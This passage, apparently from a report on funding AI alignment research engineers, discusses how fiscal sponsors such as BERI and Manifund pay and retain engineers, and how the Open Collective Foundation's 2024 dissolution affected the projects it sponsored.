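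The Center belonged to a university and already had charitable status, but it needed BERI as a convenient way to pay engineers. Evan Hubinger, then a guest manager at the fund, wrote that it would be unfortunate if the Center's researchers had to spend much of their time on engineering unrelated to alignment. He worried that a bad engineer can be worse than none, but these two engineers had already been doing the same work for the Center, and the fund had heard good things about them.

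The record doesn't list a grant term. At today's full cost of $400,000 a year per engineer, $48,000 would pay for one engineer for about six weeks, or two for about three. The engineers may have cost less in 2021, worked part-time, or had other income, but $48,000 was clearly little for two people to live on for long. The fund's account doesn't cover whether BERI formally employed them or how long they stayed.

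Manifund's role is closer to passing on grants. It has provided fiscal sponsorship and payments for a $1 million round of AI safety grants. A small team could receive money through such a round without first becoming a charity, and might get it sooner. But to offer an engineer a job with insurance, the team still has to find an employer for them.

### Would a sponsor keep an engineer in alignment?

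Fiscal sponsorship could plausibly improve retention by giving engineers a stable employer, benefits, and sometimes an opening on another of the sponsor's projects. However, no study seems to have compared how long engineers stay at sponsored and independent groups.

Suppose an engineer's project runs out of money on 30 June and expects a new grant on 1 October. If the job is funded from the project's budget, as it was at the Open Collective Foundation, there is no money to pay the engineer in July. The sponsor could pay the salary from its own reserve, but an independent nonprofit with the same savings could do that just as well.

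An engineer's chance of moving to another project under the same sponsor depends on how many alignment projects the sponsor runs. If it has 20, and each has a 5% chance of needing a suitable engineer during the three-month gap, the chance of at least one vacancy is 64%. If it has two, along with hundreds of projects in other fields, the chance is about 10%. A specialist sponsor is therefore much more useful to an engineer than a general one, although the engineer could apply for the same vacancies without sharing a sponsor with those projects. Sharing a sponsor adds an introduction, an easier transfer and perhaps uninterrupted health insurance.

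A sponsor is well placed to fill the gap between a grant's approval and its payment. Coefficient almost always pays the grants it approves, but the money takes weeks to arrive. A sponsor with some cash could advance the salary during that wait at very little risk. For our engineer, that would mean lending about $24,000 to cover the median wait at a US nonprofit, or $83,000 at a university abroad. Lending before the funder had decided would be much riskier.

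A sponsor could also help an engineer stay by taking over the director's administrative work, leaving the director more time for fundraising. In a very small team, the engineer may otherwise have to run the payroll.

### When the sponsor closes

A sponsor can fail even when its projects have plenty of money. On 28 February 2024 the Open Collective Foundation, which sponsored more than 600 projects in many fields, announced it would dissolve at the end of the year. It had tripled in size as demand grew during the pandemic without building the systems it needed, according to *ANNOUNCEMENT* (Strode, 2024). Its email to the projects added that it couldn't sustain so many complex services or the fees it paid for its software platform. It had stopped taking new projects in late 2023 to fix these problems, then decided it couldn't afford the necessary changes.

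The Open Collective Foundation gave projects these dates:

| Date in 2024 | Deadline | Time after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Last day to accept donations | 16 days |
| 30 June | Last day to have employees | 4 months |
| 30 September | Last day to spend or transfer money | 7 months |

A week later, Strode (2024) assured the projects in *Dissolution Update For Collectives* that their balances were accurate and insured. A project with two years of funding could keep its money by moving it to another charity, but anyone the foundation employed for that project needed a new employer by the end of June. The project also had only 16 days to redirect any incoming grant instalment.

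The foundation gave its own staff even less time and laid off several of them on the day of the announcement to save money. Mike Strode, who had stayed to help the projects, left in June, and by October one employee remained to handle the closure.

The foundation's offer to employ project workers lasted about 31 months, from November 2021 to June 2024, which is almost exactly the median stated term of the alignment grants described earlier. An engineer who joined in 2021 to have a stable employer would have been about as secure with a good grant.

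Acuay and Westdijk (2024) reported in *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* that by October 2024, many projects had moved to new sponsors or become charities themselves, while many others had closed. They did not say how many workers lost their jobs. Even if a project moved, its new sponsor might only pass on grants and not employ anyone. The project's engineers would then have needed a separate employer and new health insurance.
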